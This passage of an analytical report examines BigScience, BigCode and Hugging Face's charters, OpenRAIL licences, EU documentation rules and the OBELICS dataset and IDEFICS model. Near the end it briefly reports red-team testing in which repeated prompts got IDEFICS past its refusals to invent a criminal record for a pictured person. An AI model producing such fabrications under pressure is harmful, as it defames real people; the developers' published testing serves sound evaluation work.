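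People outside the project had even less influence. Pistilli and colleagues say the drafting drew on discourse ethics, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in free and equal discussion. BigScience held its discussion among its members, but its model would also affect people who wrote the training texts and people who might later be deceived by someone using it. Few of them can have known about the discussion.

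#### The critics of participation

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation makes a project look fairer by involving people who gain little from it. They describe three forms of participation. In participation as work, people supply data or labour for a system, often without knowing it, as when a web user identifies traffic lights to prove she is human. In participation as consultation, designers ask people's opinions in a workshop or other short exercise. Participation as justice is a lasting partnership that benefits both sides. According to *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024), communities in such a partnership also help decide whether to build the model at all.

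All three forms of participation apply to BigScience to some degree. The people whose web pages ended up in the training data participated only through their work. Volunteers who only answered the questionnaire took part in a consultation. Those who led working groups for a year came closer to a partnership. The volunteers could influence how BigScience built the model, but they joined after the founders had decided to train a very large language model and applied for the supercomputer.

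To their credit, the organisers contacted universities, libraries and advocacy groups outside their own networks before the project's aims were settled. They tried to recruit group leaders from varied backgrounds and supported research that did not contribute to the model. Some working groups, such as those on biomedical and historical texts, became separate projects. These volunteers gained something they wanted, one of the things Sloane and colleagues ask for.

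Sloane and colleagues also want developers to offer compensation to the people whose labour improves their systems. BigScience never became a legal entity, so it could not pay its contributors. Unpaid work favours people with secure jobs or employers who give them the time, so a project that relies on it tends to get less input from everyone else.

*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) uses history to make a broader criticism. In the 1920s, British colonial governments in Africa ruled through local chiefs, which gave the appearance of participation while the empire kept control. Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on city planning, later compared forms of participation to the rungs of a ladder, from manipulation at the bottom to control at the top. She argued that when participation doesn't redistribute power, the powerful can claim to have considered all sides while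 only some of them benefit.

Birhane and colleagues use ImageNet, a dataset for training and testing image recognition systems, to show that involving many people in a project doesn't necessarily give them a say in it. More than 49,000 paid workers in 167 countries helped check its pictures, a far wider group than BigScience's, but they did not choose the dataset's purpose or categories. Birhane and colleagues still think participation is valuable, but they note that researchers have no agreed minimum standard for it. They suggest looking at factors including how much participants receive in return, how much power they gain and how long they are involved.

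More recent work has not overturned these criticisms. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites a review which found that most research on participation in AI informs or consults people without sharing control with them. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) adds that governance frameworks rarely tie what a community says to a change in the system, and proposes a ledger that would record the connection. *Voices in the Loop* (2026) maps participatory projects around the world and compares how strong the evidence for each one is. There is good evidence that people took part in the BigScience charter, but no record of which comments changed the text. BigScience could have kept one with little effort, since most of the comments were already in writing.

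#### What the organisers think went badly

Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that consensus was slow and that, when a deadline approached, Hugging Face often solved the problem by committing its own resources. They doubt that the project would have achieved as much without this help. Two of the company's employees, one of them full-time, managed the work. Akiki and colleagues present this as a lesson about planning, but a company that repeatedly rescues a volunteer project will also have more influence than its share of the votes would give it.

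The lack of a legal entity also made it harder for some companies to let their staff join, but most volunteers could start without asking their managers for formal approval. The organisers had also taken on many connected research questions at once, which made the work hard to schedule.

In the survey, members rated communication highly within their own groups but much lower between groups. Some disliked the dominance of English, and people who joined late found the many channels hard to navigate. Most of those who suggested changes wanted more steering, more funding and to join earlier. Nearly 70% said they would take part in a follow-up project, and none said they wouldn't. But only 24 people answered, and volunteers who had left in frustration were unlikely to be among them.

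### Privacy against sharing a dataset

Values that a project has agreed on can still conflict later, as privacy and the sharing of datasets can. Suppose that a team has collected 100,000 posts from an online forum to train a model, and 2,000 of them contain names, telephone numbers or other personal details. The team's software finds and removes 90% of these posts, so 200 posts still identify someone. Other researchers want the dataset to check the team's results, and the team has to decide whether to publish it.

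#### Weighing each case

Under the multimodal group's case-by-case approach, the team would ask who could be hurt, how badly, and how likely that is, and what other researchers would gain. The answers could lead to different decisions even if the numbers were the same. If the posts came from a programming forum, most of the remaining details might be work email addresses that are easy to find elsewhere, and the team could decide to publish. If they came from a forum for people with HIV, a single name could lead to someone losing their job, and the team should keep the data closed.

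Its weakness is that the result depends on who does the weighing. The team gains citations and goodwill by publishing, while strangers bear the risk. Two honest colleagues could agree on the facts and reach opposite conclusions, and both conclusions would be consistent with the charter. A person deciding whether to post on the forum could not predict what the team would do.

#### A fixed priority

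The team could instead rank its values in advance. If privacy always comes first, the team must keep both datasets closed as long as any post might identify someone. If sharing comes first, it publishes both. Either ranking makes the decision predictable, and putting privacy first protects the forum's users from a team that wants to find reasons to publish.

A strict ranking of values doesn't account for the size of a harm or benefit. If privacy always ranks above research, the smallest risk to privacy outweighs any benefit to research, and one old work address counts as much as 200 medical histories. A team can almost never be certain that a large collection of web text contains no personal details, so a strict rule would keep nearly all such collections closed. BigScience ruled out a strict ranking when it adopted value pluralism, since Akiki and colleagues say the order of the values can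 vary.

#### Specification

Medical ethics offers another method, called specification. The philosopher Henry Richardson set it out in 1990, and Tom Beauchamp and James Childress adopted it in their standard textbook on medical ethics. People who use it rewrite the conflicting principles more narrowly, stating when, for whom and by what means each one applies. Each new version must keep the purpose of the original and fit with their other commitments.

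A doctor, for example, has a duty to keep patients' secrets and a duty to protect people from harm. These duties conflict if a patient threatens to kill his neighbour. The profession can specify the first duty as keeping secrets unless silence would put an identifiable person in serious danger. The doctor, and any other doctor who later has such a patient, then knows what to do.

The team with the forum posts could specify privacy as not publishing details that identify a private person without that person's consent. It could specify sharing as giving other researchers what they need to check and repeat the work. Publishing the whole dataset was only one means to that end. The team could instead publish statistics and a small sample that someone has read line by line, and let approved researchers use the rest under an agreement. This would resolve most of the conflict, but journalists and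 amateurs without approval would still lack access to the full dataset.

BigScience did something very similar without using the term. Its data groups wrote their own, narrower statement of values, which includes privacy and consent. The main charter lists neither as a separate value. Jernite and colleagues explain that they did not equate reproducible research with open data. They planned to publish standard summaries of the texts and give researchers access for particular purposes, with local organisations managing the data from each region. They wanted a middle course between keeping everything private and using only data that anyone could safely publish. The idea of harmony comes closest to practical use in this data work.

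Even then, the groups had to make trade-offs. They used search patterns to replace personal details in the data from a general web crawl. A pattern that catches telephone numbers can also catch dates and harmless figures, and a model that never sees these will not learn how people write them. Members of several groups argued about which details to remove, and Jernite and colleagues say this "tested" their consensus process before everyone settled on a final set of patterns. Specification had narrowed a dispute about privacy in general to one about particular patterns, which people could at least try out on real text.

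A team could also abuse the method. It could specify privacy as not publishing details that were not already on the web, and then release every post on the HIV forum. This rule is precise but defeats the purpose of the original, because people wrote those posts for other members and not for a permanent public copy. Richardson requires the new rule to keep the old one's purpose, which is meant to exclude such cases, but someone has to enforce that requirement. A team is much less likely to succeed in using a definition chosen for its own convenience if it publishes its reasons and asks a few of the forum's users to comment before it decides.

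### BigCode's two statements

Hughes and colleagues, who are members of BigCode, wrote in 2023 that concerns about consent, privacy and security sometimes required trade-offs with the model's performance, but that new technical and organisational tools "more often better addressed" them. One such tool was a program that finds passwords and personal details in code, so that the team could mask them and still train on the rest.

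Looking for a tool before sacrificing a value is good advice, and neither case-by-case weighing nor a fixed ranking includes that step. But a tool usually makes a conflict smaller without removing it. In the forum example, better software might leave 20 identifying posts instead of 200, and the team would still have to decide about those 20. Tools also take money and time, which a small project may not have. Hughes and colleagues do not list the conflicts they faced, so readers cannot check how often a tool was enough.

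The other statement is closer to a fixed priority. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, the report on BigCode's second generation of models, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) write that decisions "always yielded to the more responsible option", even when this might limit the model's adoption or later research. The two statements are compatible, because a team could look for a tool first and, if none worked, choose the responsible option and accept lower performance.

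But "always" is hard to believe. According to the same report, the second dataset, unlike the first, includes code for which the team found no licence. Under American copyright law, as Pistilli and colleagues point out, copying unlicensed code requires the owner's permission by default, although an exception such as fair use may apply. BigCode left out code under "copyleft" licences, which require people who adapt the code to share their version on the same terms, partly because it was unsure how those programmers felt about their code being used for training. It had no better evidence of what the owners of unlicensed code wanted. The team did let programmers remove their work, and its decision may be defensible, but leaving out the unlicensed code would have been more cautious.

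A rule that puts responsibility first also requires people to agree on which option is responsible. In the forum example, one researcher could argue for closing the data to protect the users, and another for letting outsiders check a model that will affect thousands of people, and both could call their choice responsible. To make its claim testable, BigCode would have to publish the decisions on which the two sides disagreed, including the option it rejected and the drawbacks of the one it chose.

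## How a charter is tied to licences and model documentation

A project that wants to influence people outside it who download its model has to include its charter's values in other documents. Pistilli and colleagues distinguish three documents: the charter covers how people *ought* to use a model, the licence covers how they *shall* use it, and the model card covers how they *can* use it.

BigScience's charter, licence and model card each deal with personal information differently. The charter promises researchers guidance on respecting privacy rights, as part of the value of responsibility. The licence forbids users to generate personal details "that can be used to harm an individual". The model card warns that the model may contain personal information. Someone who read only the card would learn that the model might produce a person's address, but not whether users are allowed to request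 it.

In this scheme, the charter's values shape what the licence forbids and what the model card reports, and the card's test results show the licence's drafters which harms are realistic. BigScience's licence, dated 19 May 2022, names both the charter and the model cards as sources in its preamble. But BigScience uploaded the public copy of the charter in June, and the version of the card that Pistilli and colleagues reprint is from 6 July. The licence's drafters must have worked from earlier versions, which suggests that the three documents were developed in parallel.

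### Two values in three documents

Pistilli and colleagues follow two of BigScience's values, reproducibility and accessibility, from one document to the next.

| | Reproducibility | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Other researchers can repeat the experiments | People outside the field can understand the work, as a means to openness |
| Licence | Anyone may copy, study and modify the model without paying | Anyone may pass the model on, provided the restrictions on its use go with it |
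| Model card | Lists the hardware, software and design, with a link to training instructions | Explains who each section is useful for |

The licence alone does little to make the model reproducible. According to the model card, BigScience trained its model, BLOOM, on 384 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A university laboratory with eight such processors is allowed to repeat the training but doesn't have enough hardware to do it. It would also need the training data, which the licence doesn't cover. Most outsiders can only rerun tests on the finished model.

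Documentation can feed back into a charter. Pistilli and colleagues argue that technical facts show whether a value is feasible and give a project reason to question it. Given the hardware figures, BigScience could have promised that others could repeat its tests, while acknowledging that only a few institutions could attempt full retraining. Similarly, if tests had shown that BLOOM wrote well in French but badly in Yoruba, members would have had reason to set a quality standard for each language instead of a target for the number of languages. But Pistilli and colleagues give no example of a test result that changed BigScience's charter, and the workshop closed in the same month it released the model.

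The link between accessibility and the licence is less convincing. The charter uses "accessibility" to mean explaining research to the public, whereas the licence permits people to have and share a file. Being allowed to download 176 billion parameters does not help a teacher understand them. The licence terms follow more naturally from openness, the value that accessibility is supposed to serve. The model card is closer to the charter's meaning, although a general reader will struggle with its section on layers and attention heads.

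### What an OpenRAIL licence allows and forbids

RAIL stands for Responsible AI License, and researchers first proposed such licences in 2018. The "Open" versions combine broad permission with a list of forbidden uses. Under paragraph 2 of the BigScience licence, anyone may copy, modify and distribute BLOOM free of charge, for ever and anywhere in the world. Commercial use is allowed. Paragraph 5 then forbids the uses listed in an attachment, which has 13 entries. They include using the model:

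- to generate or spread verifiably false information in order to harm others (entry c);
- to publish text without making clear that a machine wrote it (entry e);
- to make fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights (entry h);
- to give medical advice or interpret medical results (entry l);
- to produce information for law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes, such as a prediction that someone will commit a crime (entry m).

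Some entries are easier to apply than others. The ban on medical advice has no exceptions, so a clinic that used BLOOM to explain blood tests would break it even if a doctor checked every answer. The ban on false information depends on the user's purpose, which is harder to prove. The list doesn't mention weapons, although Meta's licence for Llama 2 does. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) compares seven licences of this kind and groups their 77 clauses into 22 restrictions. Almost all the licences cover discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, while fewer cover military use or health.

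The licence also requires people to pass the restrictions on. Under paragraph 4(a), anyone who distributes BLOOM or a modified version must include them "as an enforceable provision" in the agreement with the next user. Modified versions include new models trained on BLOOM's output to perform similarly. A company that trains BLOOM further on legal texts and sells access to the result may charge what it likes and keep its improvements secret, but its customers must accept the same restrictions, and so must anyone they pass the model to. This is similar to a copyleft licence such as the GPL, a common licence for open-source software, except that BLOOM's licence passes on prohibitions and doesn't require anyone to share their improvements.

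BigCode revised the BigScience text for its StarCoder models. It added a ban on generating malware and dropped a requirement to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. BigCode explains in its FAQ that a company may reword the restrictions to suit its own contracts, as long as the new wording achieves the same purpose.

BigCode also made documentation a legal duty. According to the licence text published by AboutCode, anyone who shares the model must keep its documentation, and anyone who shares a modified version must add documentation "of the same or better quality" that describes the changes. BigCode interprets this as requiring the same sections as StarCoder's model card, with similar accuracy. A developer who retrained StarCoder to write database queries therefore could not publish it with only a two-line description.

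BigCode's documentation rule goes against common practice. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which mapped the family trees of models on Hugging Face, found that a parent model's card was on average about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it. About 30% of the derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Most of these models were not under BigCode's licence, so the figures do not measure breaches of its rule, and a short card can still be accurate. But the figures suggest that few developers would write thorough documentation unless they were required to.

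### Who would notice a breach

Even supporters of these licences admit that breaches are hard to detect. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) describe the available tools as "severely lacking". Software that scans code can find a program that loads BLOOM, but usually cannot tell whether the program writes children's stories or fake news. The researchers suggest hidden fingerprints in models, watermarks in outputs and public channels for complaints. A large company might be able to monitor how people use its model, but a small research group has little chance of doing so.

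*BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, written by the licence's drafters, replies that the restrictions deter people even if nobody enforces them, because enforcement always remains possible. It also concedes that deterrence will sometimes fail. Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licences, partly agrees. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (Mitchell, 2023), he argues that a credible legal threat can work surprisingly well against people who read the terms and who could be found and held to account.

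A licence that restricts use may have the most influence on cautious organisations. A hospital's lawyers may stop it from using BLOOM for diagnosis, while an anonymous harasser ignores the terms. Such a licence can also put off people with harmless plans. In the Hugging Face discussion *License*, Asaf-Yehudai praised a model under BigCode's licence but asked for a more permissive one, because he had understood from lawyers that the terms could limit commercial use. A member of the Hugging Face team replied that the model had to inherit the terms of the one it was built on.

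Licence terms also tend to disappear as people reuse models. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced models into about 140,000 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It checked that each program called the model, then compared the licences. Only 0.4% of the projects that used models under AI-specific licences kept those licence terms. By the study's rules, 35.5% of all links between a model and a project broke the model's licence.

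That second figure depends heavily on which compatibility rules are used. When Jewitt and colleagues applied a European Commission compatibility table designed for ordinary software, the rate fell to 3.2%, because the table does not cover restrictions on how people use a model. Their own rules may be too strict for some projects. A program that downloads BLOOM from Hugging Face when it runs does not contain a copy of the model, so its author might not be distributing BLOOM. The study is good evidence that programmers seldom repeat the restrictions, but weaker evidence that a third of these links are unlawful. It also does not count forbidden uses, since a program can omit the terms and still do nothing harmful.

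### Who could sue, and under which law

Mitchell imagines that BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass him online. He cannot tell from the licence whether he could sue the harasser, whether BigScience could, or whether the company would have to. The licence requires the company to include enforceable restrictions in its terms, but does not clearly require it to enforce them.

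BigScience would have had particular trouble bringing a case because it never became a legal entity. Its licence names "the participants of BigScience" as the licensor, so a court might first have to establish which of several hundred volunteers and their employers owned any rights. Two companies backed BigCode and one backed Hugging Face's multimodal group, which makes a lawsuit more plausible for those projects.

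Mitchell thinks a stronger licence could fix some of this. It could require developers to enforce the restrictions against their own users and report suspected breaches, and it could state that victims may sue. This would put a heavier burden on everyone who shares a model, and small developers might choose a different licence. The drafters let the licensor decide whether to enforce the licence.

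The legal basis for a claim is also uncertain. The German and American rulings on copyright infringement concerned code that people had written. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that copyright probably doesn't protect a model's parameters, because a training process produces them without a human author. Even if a court found an author, they argue, the parameters are probably functional, and copyright doesn't protect functional elements. If this is right, a licensor can't rely on copyright to stop a forbidden use.

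The licensor would then have to rely on contract law, which generally binds only those who agreed to the terms. BigCode prepared for this by making users accept its licence before they can download StarCoder, and it describes the licence as a contract that includes copyright and patent permissions. This strengthens a claim against someone who accepted the licence, but helps much less against someone who gets a copy from a file-sharing site without accepting it.

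Another remedy, in paragraph 7 of the BigScience licence, is the right to restrict a user's access remotely. BigCode's licence has a similar provision, but BigCode admits that its model has no built-in mechanism for this. A company that runs the model on its own servers can cut off a customer, but nobody can remotely switch off a copy on someone else's computer.

McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that courts had not yet tested clauses of this kind. Without a ruling, neither licensors nor users can be sure whether the restrictions are enforceable.

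### The conflict with open source

The most widely used definition of open-source software, maintained by the non-profit Open Source Initiative, does not allow a licence to restrict what people use a program for. An OpenRAIL licence therefore fails the definition, as BigCode acknowledges. Free-software advocates object partly on principle. They count the right to run a program for any purpose as the first of four basic freedoms, and they do not want each developer to decide which purposes are acceptable.

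McDuff and colleagues warned in 2024 that a developer who builds on GPL code might be unable to use an OpenRAIL licence, because the GPL restricts what terms may be added. If a system combines several models with different lists of forbidden uses, its developer will probably have to follow the strictest list. Standard wording would reduce confusion, but a robotics team and a hospital have good reasons to forbid different things.

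Supporters reply that developers would otherwise have to choose between keeping a model closed and letting people do anything with it. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had adopted such licences, and all of them felt this tension. Many open-source programmers, however, do not accept that they should control how others use their work.

For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), David Gray Widder and colleagues interviewed contributors to an open-source tool for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of people. The contributors often saw the technology as neutral or inevitable, and they treated the freedom to use code for any purpose as a limit on what they could do about abuse. Because the code was open, outsiders could inspect it and correct harmful faults, but the developers had almost no control over someone who used a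 working tool to make pornography of a person without consent.

The contributors still had some influence, since they could refuse to help people with abusive projects and set expectations in the community's discussion channels. Pistilli and colleagues hope that licences will work similarly, by making certain restrictions a normal part of sharing a model. However, one deepfake project is a small and unusual sample, and its contributors had chosen to work on a technology that many others avoid. The study shows how open-source norms can discourage control over use, but not how many developers share that view.

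### Gaining or losing ground

The share of models under RAIL licences rose quickly and then fell, according to the two studies by McDuff and colleagues.

| Date | Share of licensed models on Hugging Face under a RAIL licence | Number |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 1% | 209 |
| January 2023 | 10% | 4,035 |
| January 2024 | 24.0% | 41,700 |
| 2025 | 12.1% | roughly 78,000 |

The last number is an estimate based on the almost 650,000 models that had a licence, and the two studies may have defined the category slightly differently. McDuff and colleagues say adoption is increasing, which seems true of the number of models but not their share. In the 2025 study, 61.5% of the models had conventional open-source licences.

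Much of the early growth probably came from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its developers released it under a RAIL licence, and thousands of people then published their own versions. Text-to-image models were the most common type under these licences in the 2024 study. A count of models therefore exaggerates how many developers deliberately chose a RAIL licence. RAIL licences ranked only fourth by downloads.

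Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, also weighted their figures by downloads when they examined the licences of each week's most popular models from June 2020 to August 2025. Models whose licences included an acceptable-use policy, or list of forbidden uses, received 14.5% of downloads in 2023 and 9.7% in both 2024 and 2025. Their discussion describes licences with conditions on use as increasing, but these figures show a lower share after 2023.

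Several prominent developers have also loosened their licence terms. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, restricted the use of its V3 model but released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The Allen Institute for AI first published its Dolma dataset with restrictions on use and later removed them. Google released the parameters of Gemma 2 under its own terms, which prohibited some uses, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). By November 2026, a Gemma 4 model and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 were both available under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence, according to *One Offset, Many Models* (2026).

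Stable Diffusion's developers switched to an open-source licence and then returned to a RAIL licence. PEReN, a French government office that advises on digital regulation, prefers very open models whose licences rule out unethical use. An online tool for assembling custom RAIL licences produced 308 in its first 14 months. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) still found OpenRAIL licences in use, mostly on language and multimodal models, but more than a third of the models and other artefacts it covered had no declared licence.

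On balance, these licences became less popular in 2025 and 2026, particularly among the leading developers of open models. Thousands of older models still carry them, but a developer who wants others to build on a new model now has many competitors whose licences impose fewer conditions.

### IDEFICS and the permissive alternative

Hugging Face's multimodal group built IDEFICS in 2023 by connecting two existing models with newly trained parameters. It released those parameters under the MIT licence rather than an OpenRAIL licence, although colleagues at the company had helped write one. The underlying language model, Meta's LLaMA, had research-only terms that limited use of the complete system, but those terms expressed Meta's policy, not the group's charter.

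The group's own list of unacceptable uses, which includes harassment, disinformation and decisions about people's jobs or credit, appeared only in the model card. Someone who used IDEFICS to insult strangers would have gone against the card and the charter without breaking the MIT licence. In 2024 the company released Idefics2 under Apache 2.0, the same licence as the components it was built on, so Meta's restrictions no longer applied.

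This choice does not fit the 2022 charter very well. The group had promised access only within the intended scope, but neither permissive licence limits use to that scope. In effect, openness took priority over the content policy. An OpenRAIL licence would probably have made little difference to a determined abuser, but it would have given Hugging Face grounds to demand that an identifiable company stop. Unlike BigScience, Hugging Face could have gone to court.

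### Model cards and the EU AI Act

In 2023, while European lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, Pistilli and colleagues predicted that developers would use the model card format to comply with its Articles 11 and 13 and Annex IV, which deal with high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. They did not expect the documentation requirements to change much.

The final Act requires much of what a good model card contains. The provider of a high-risk system must describe its purpose, design, data, accuracy and known risks, and must give customers instructions for using it. But the provider must also document its risk management, human oversight arrangements and plan for monitoring the system after sale. A card for BLOOM could supply some of this information for a recruitment tool built on it. The company selling the tool would have to write the rest, because it is responsible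 for the finished system.

Lawmakers also added rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. These rules have applied since August 2025 and are closer to the work of projects like BigScience. Under Article 53, developers must record the model's architecture, size, training process, data, energy use, licence and any acceptable-use policy. Model cards commonly include nearly all of these. European law therefore requires many developers to document their restrictions on use, though not to adopt a charter.

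The main difference is who can read the information. A model card is public, whereas the developer must give the full technical documentation only to regulators who ask for it, and a shorter version to companies that build on the model. The Act requires only a summary of the training content to be public. The European Commission's code of practice, a voluntary guide to compliance published in July 2025, includes a standard documentation form and encourages companies to consider publishing the information, but doesn't oblige them to. The prediction was therefore right about much of the content but wrong about the format, because a company can comply without publishing anything recognisable as a model card.

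Open-source models are exempt from both kinds of technical documentation unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. To qualify, the developer must publish the model's parameters and basic information about it, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it freely. Apache 2.0 clearly meets this condition, but a licence that forbids many uses may not. A developer who adds restrictions for ethical reasons could therefore have more paperwork than one who adds none. Even exempt developers must have a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

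The developers of the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 combined several of these approaches in 2026. EPFL reports that they released its parameters under Apache 2.0 but require people to accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading them from Hugging Face. They also published a training summary that follows the Commission's template and a document on transparency and copyright for the code of practice, though they do not claim that these satisfy the law. The download requirement shows users the forbidden uses while keeping a standard licence, but Apache 2.0 does not require those users to pass the policy on, so anyone who gets a copy from them may never see it.

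## What stated values changed in datasets and models

A project's data, tests and documentation are a better place to look for the effects of a charter than its licence, because they depend only on the developers and not on the people who download the model. Outsiders can compare the 2022 charter of Hugging Face's multimodal group with the OBELICS dataset and the IDEFICS model, which the group released a year later. About three quarters of the model's training data came from OBELICS.

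*OBELICS*, the dataset's paper, links to the charter in the ethical discussion at its end and states that these values "motivated the careful crafting of the content filters." It gives two examples: the removal of images whose creators had refused AI training, and repeated work on the filters for pornography. The table adds the charter's other commitments.

| Commitment in the 2022 charter | What the team did | What remained |
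|---|---|---|
| Prevent violations of copyright and other rights | Removed images whose owners had opted out of AI training | Nobody asked the other owners |
| Prevent harmful content | Removed about 1% of documents for sexual images | Some pornography and reports of shootings |
| Prevent the generation of personal information | Took no extra measures; checked 250 documents by hand | Probably some personal details |
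| Prevent incautious use in fields such as medicine | Declared high-stakes uses out of scope | The model still gave a diagnosis from a chest X-ray |
| Fairness | Compared the model's answers about people by race and gender | Differences in the words it used |
| Transparency | Published a browsable map of 11 million documents and an estimate of 65.57 tonnes of carbon dioxide | The map covers about 8% of the dataset |
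| Open and reproducible work | Released the dataset, code and model | The model depends on parts whose makers shared less |
| Self-criticism | Tried to make the model misbehave and published the results | Known faults in the released model |
| Credit | Required people who train models on the dataset to disclose it | The terms do little for the original creators |

### Consent and sexual content

The team used a register run by the company Spawning to find images that creators had withdrawn. This removed 0.047% of the images, probably around 660,000, since the collection held about 1.4 billion at that point, counting duplicates. The small share does not show that the other creators agreed, because many had never heard of the register. The researchers considered it impractical to ask every website for explicit consent, but they offered to accept later removal requests.

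The register protected only some of the people whose material was in the dataset. OBELICS also contains 115 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, and the team describes no similar check for the people who wrote it. The register also did not help most people who appear in the pictures, because it recorded the wishes of copyright owners, who are usually not the people photographed. Of the 250 documents the team read, 46% had images with faces.

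To filter out sexual content, the team removed text with too many flagged words, and images whose web addresses contained "porn", "sex" or "xxx". It then ran a free image classifier and deleted the whole document if the classifier marked any image as pornographic.

The classifier often marked ordinary portraits of women as pornographic, which did not happen with portraits of men, and it misclassified people of colour more often than others. A stricter setting would have removed more pornography, but also more harmless pictures of women and people of colour. The team chose a setting that kept such mistakes as low as possible and accepted that more sexual content would get through. Two of the charter's aims conflicted here, and the researchers explained which one they favoured. But they published no error rates for the setting they chose, so readers cannot tell how many portraits it wrongly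 removed or how much pornography it missed.

The map of the dataset still has a cluster named "Sex", which consists mostly of descriptions of pornographic films, with images. Other clusters contain advertisements for sex workers and reports of violent shootings. The team found no sexual images in its sample of 250 documents, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, which would be 1.7 million of the dataset's 141 million documents.

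### Personal information and medical answers

The ban on generating personal information was the most testable entry in the charter's content policy, but it had the least effect on the data. The researchers say they took no additional measures to remove personal details. They checked by hand and found no obvious personal information, except about celebrities and people in the news, but concede that the dataset probably contains some.

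The multimodal group could have done more. Multimodal C4, a similar dataset that another team released at about the same time, included a version with fewer faces, and BigScience had already used search patterns to replace personal details in web text. The multimodal group says it chose its safeguards partly by "tool availability", which would explain the difference. A register of opt-outs and a pornography classifier already existed, but the group would have had to adapt or build a tool for personal details in mixed text and images.

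The team relied on a warning to address medical use. In the model card, Hugging Face describes giving IDEFICS a chest X-ray and asking whether it showed any medical problems. The model's output was that the X-ray appeared to show a collapsed lung. Hugging Face strongly discourages medical use without proper adaptation and evaluation, but someone who only uses a demo of the model may never read the card.

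The developers had a way to influence such answers. When testers showed the model two people and asked it to rank them by trustworthiness, it usually declined. The developers could have tried to train it to decline medical questions too, but that would have made it less useful to a hospital researcher who wanted to adapt it carefully. The charter opposes only incautious use, so it allows either choice. An answer that mentioned the model's limits and advised the user to see a doctor would have fitted the charter better than a bare diagnosis.

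Testers also got past the refusals after enough attempts. When they asked for two paragraphs about the criminal history of a person in a photograph, the model generated an invented record of assault, drug possession and illegal gun ownership. The developers published this example, as their commitment to self-criticism required, but still released the model. This shows that they treated the content policy as a list of things to warn about and reduce, not as conditions for release.

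### How the team tested for bias

The charter called for reviews of bias in both the data and the outputs. To review the outputs, the team gave the model a picture of a person and asked it to describe the person's appearance, then write a résumé, a dating profile, or the opening of a news article about the person's recent arrest. A picture does not show someone's degree or alleged crime, so the model had to make these details up, and the team could check whether they varied with race and gender.

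The pictures came from two collections. FairFace contains 108,501 photographs, balanced across seven racial groups and labeled for race, gender and age. Stable Bias contains portraits that image generators made from descriptions of, for example, a person of a given ethnicity and gender "at work".

The team then compared the words in the answers. It used a standard measure called TF-IDF, which gives a word a high score if it is frequent in one text but rare across the whole collection. The researchers averaged these scores for each gender and ethnic group and looked for the words whose averages differed most. They found that:

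- in résumés based on FairFace, "financial", "development", "product" and "software" appeared more often for men;
- in résumés based on the artificial portraits, "data" and "science" appeared more often for people labelled non-binary;
- in arrest stories based on FairFace, "theft" appeared more often for East Asian, Indian, Black and Southeast Asian people than for White and Middle Eastern people.

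The card gives no result for the dating profiles. The team also ran all the answers through a program that detects toxic language. It flagged very few, and most of those were harmless, such as a description of a T-shirt with a swear word on it. A project that relied on this program alone would have found almost no problems, because a résumé can be polite and still steer women away from software jobs.

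These findings show that the model treated groups differently, but not by how much. The card omits how often each word appeared and whether chance could explain the gaps. If "theft" appeared in 11% of stories about one group and 10% of those about another, few people would worry, but 30% against 10% would be serious. The team published the generated answers, so other researchers can count the words themselves.

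The team did report figures for a second test, in which it asked the models to identify the gender, race and age of people in FairFace. The larger model was right about gender 95.8% of the time and about race 64.1%. Its accuracy on race varied between groups, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 16.1 percentage points. After further training to make the model better at conversation, the spread rose to 25.6 points, while average accuracy hardly changed. The smaller model's accuracy also became less even. A team that had set a limit on such gaps in advance would have had to decide whether the conversational version was ready.

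The researchers acknowledged that web collections under-represent some groups and contain unintended biases, and they hoped others would audit theirs. They therefore carried out one of the two reviews themselves and made the other easier for outsiders to do. The card lists the differences their review found as limitations and doesn't describe any change to the model in response.

### Openness and the carbon estimate

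The commitment to transparency let outsiders find out more about the training data. DeepMind had not released the web documents behind Flamingo, the model that IDEFICS was modeled on. But anyone can look up the most common sources in OBELICS. For example, 434,498 documents come from the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, nearly three times as many as from English Wikipedia. Someone who considers the tabloid unsuitable as training data can remove those pages and train a model on the rest.

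This openness did not extend to the parts the team took from others. In the first round of training, the team left Meta's LLaMA and the image model unchanged and adjusted only the parameters that connect them, about 14 billion out of 80 billion. The team's filters therefore did not affect what LLaMA had already learned from Meta's data. The datasets for the conversational version all came in some way from ChatGPT or GPT-4, which OpenAI keeps closed. Another laboratory could repeat the team's own steps but could not reproduce all the models and data they relied on.

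In the unusually detailed carbon estimate, training the larger model accounts for 39.5 of the 65.57 tonnes and preliminary experiments for 16.7. The experiments used about twice as many GPU hours as that training run but caused less than half the emissions, because the team ran them in France and trained the final models in the western United States. According to the card, emissions per kilowatt-hour were 57 grams of carbon dioxide in France and 288 grams in the western United States. At the French rate, training the larger model would have emitted about 8 tonnes.

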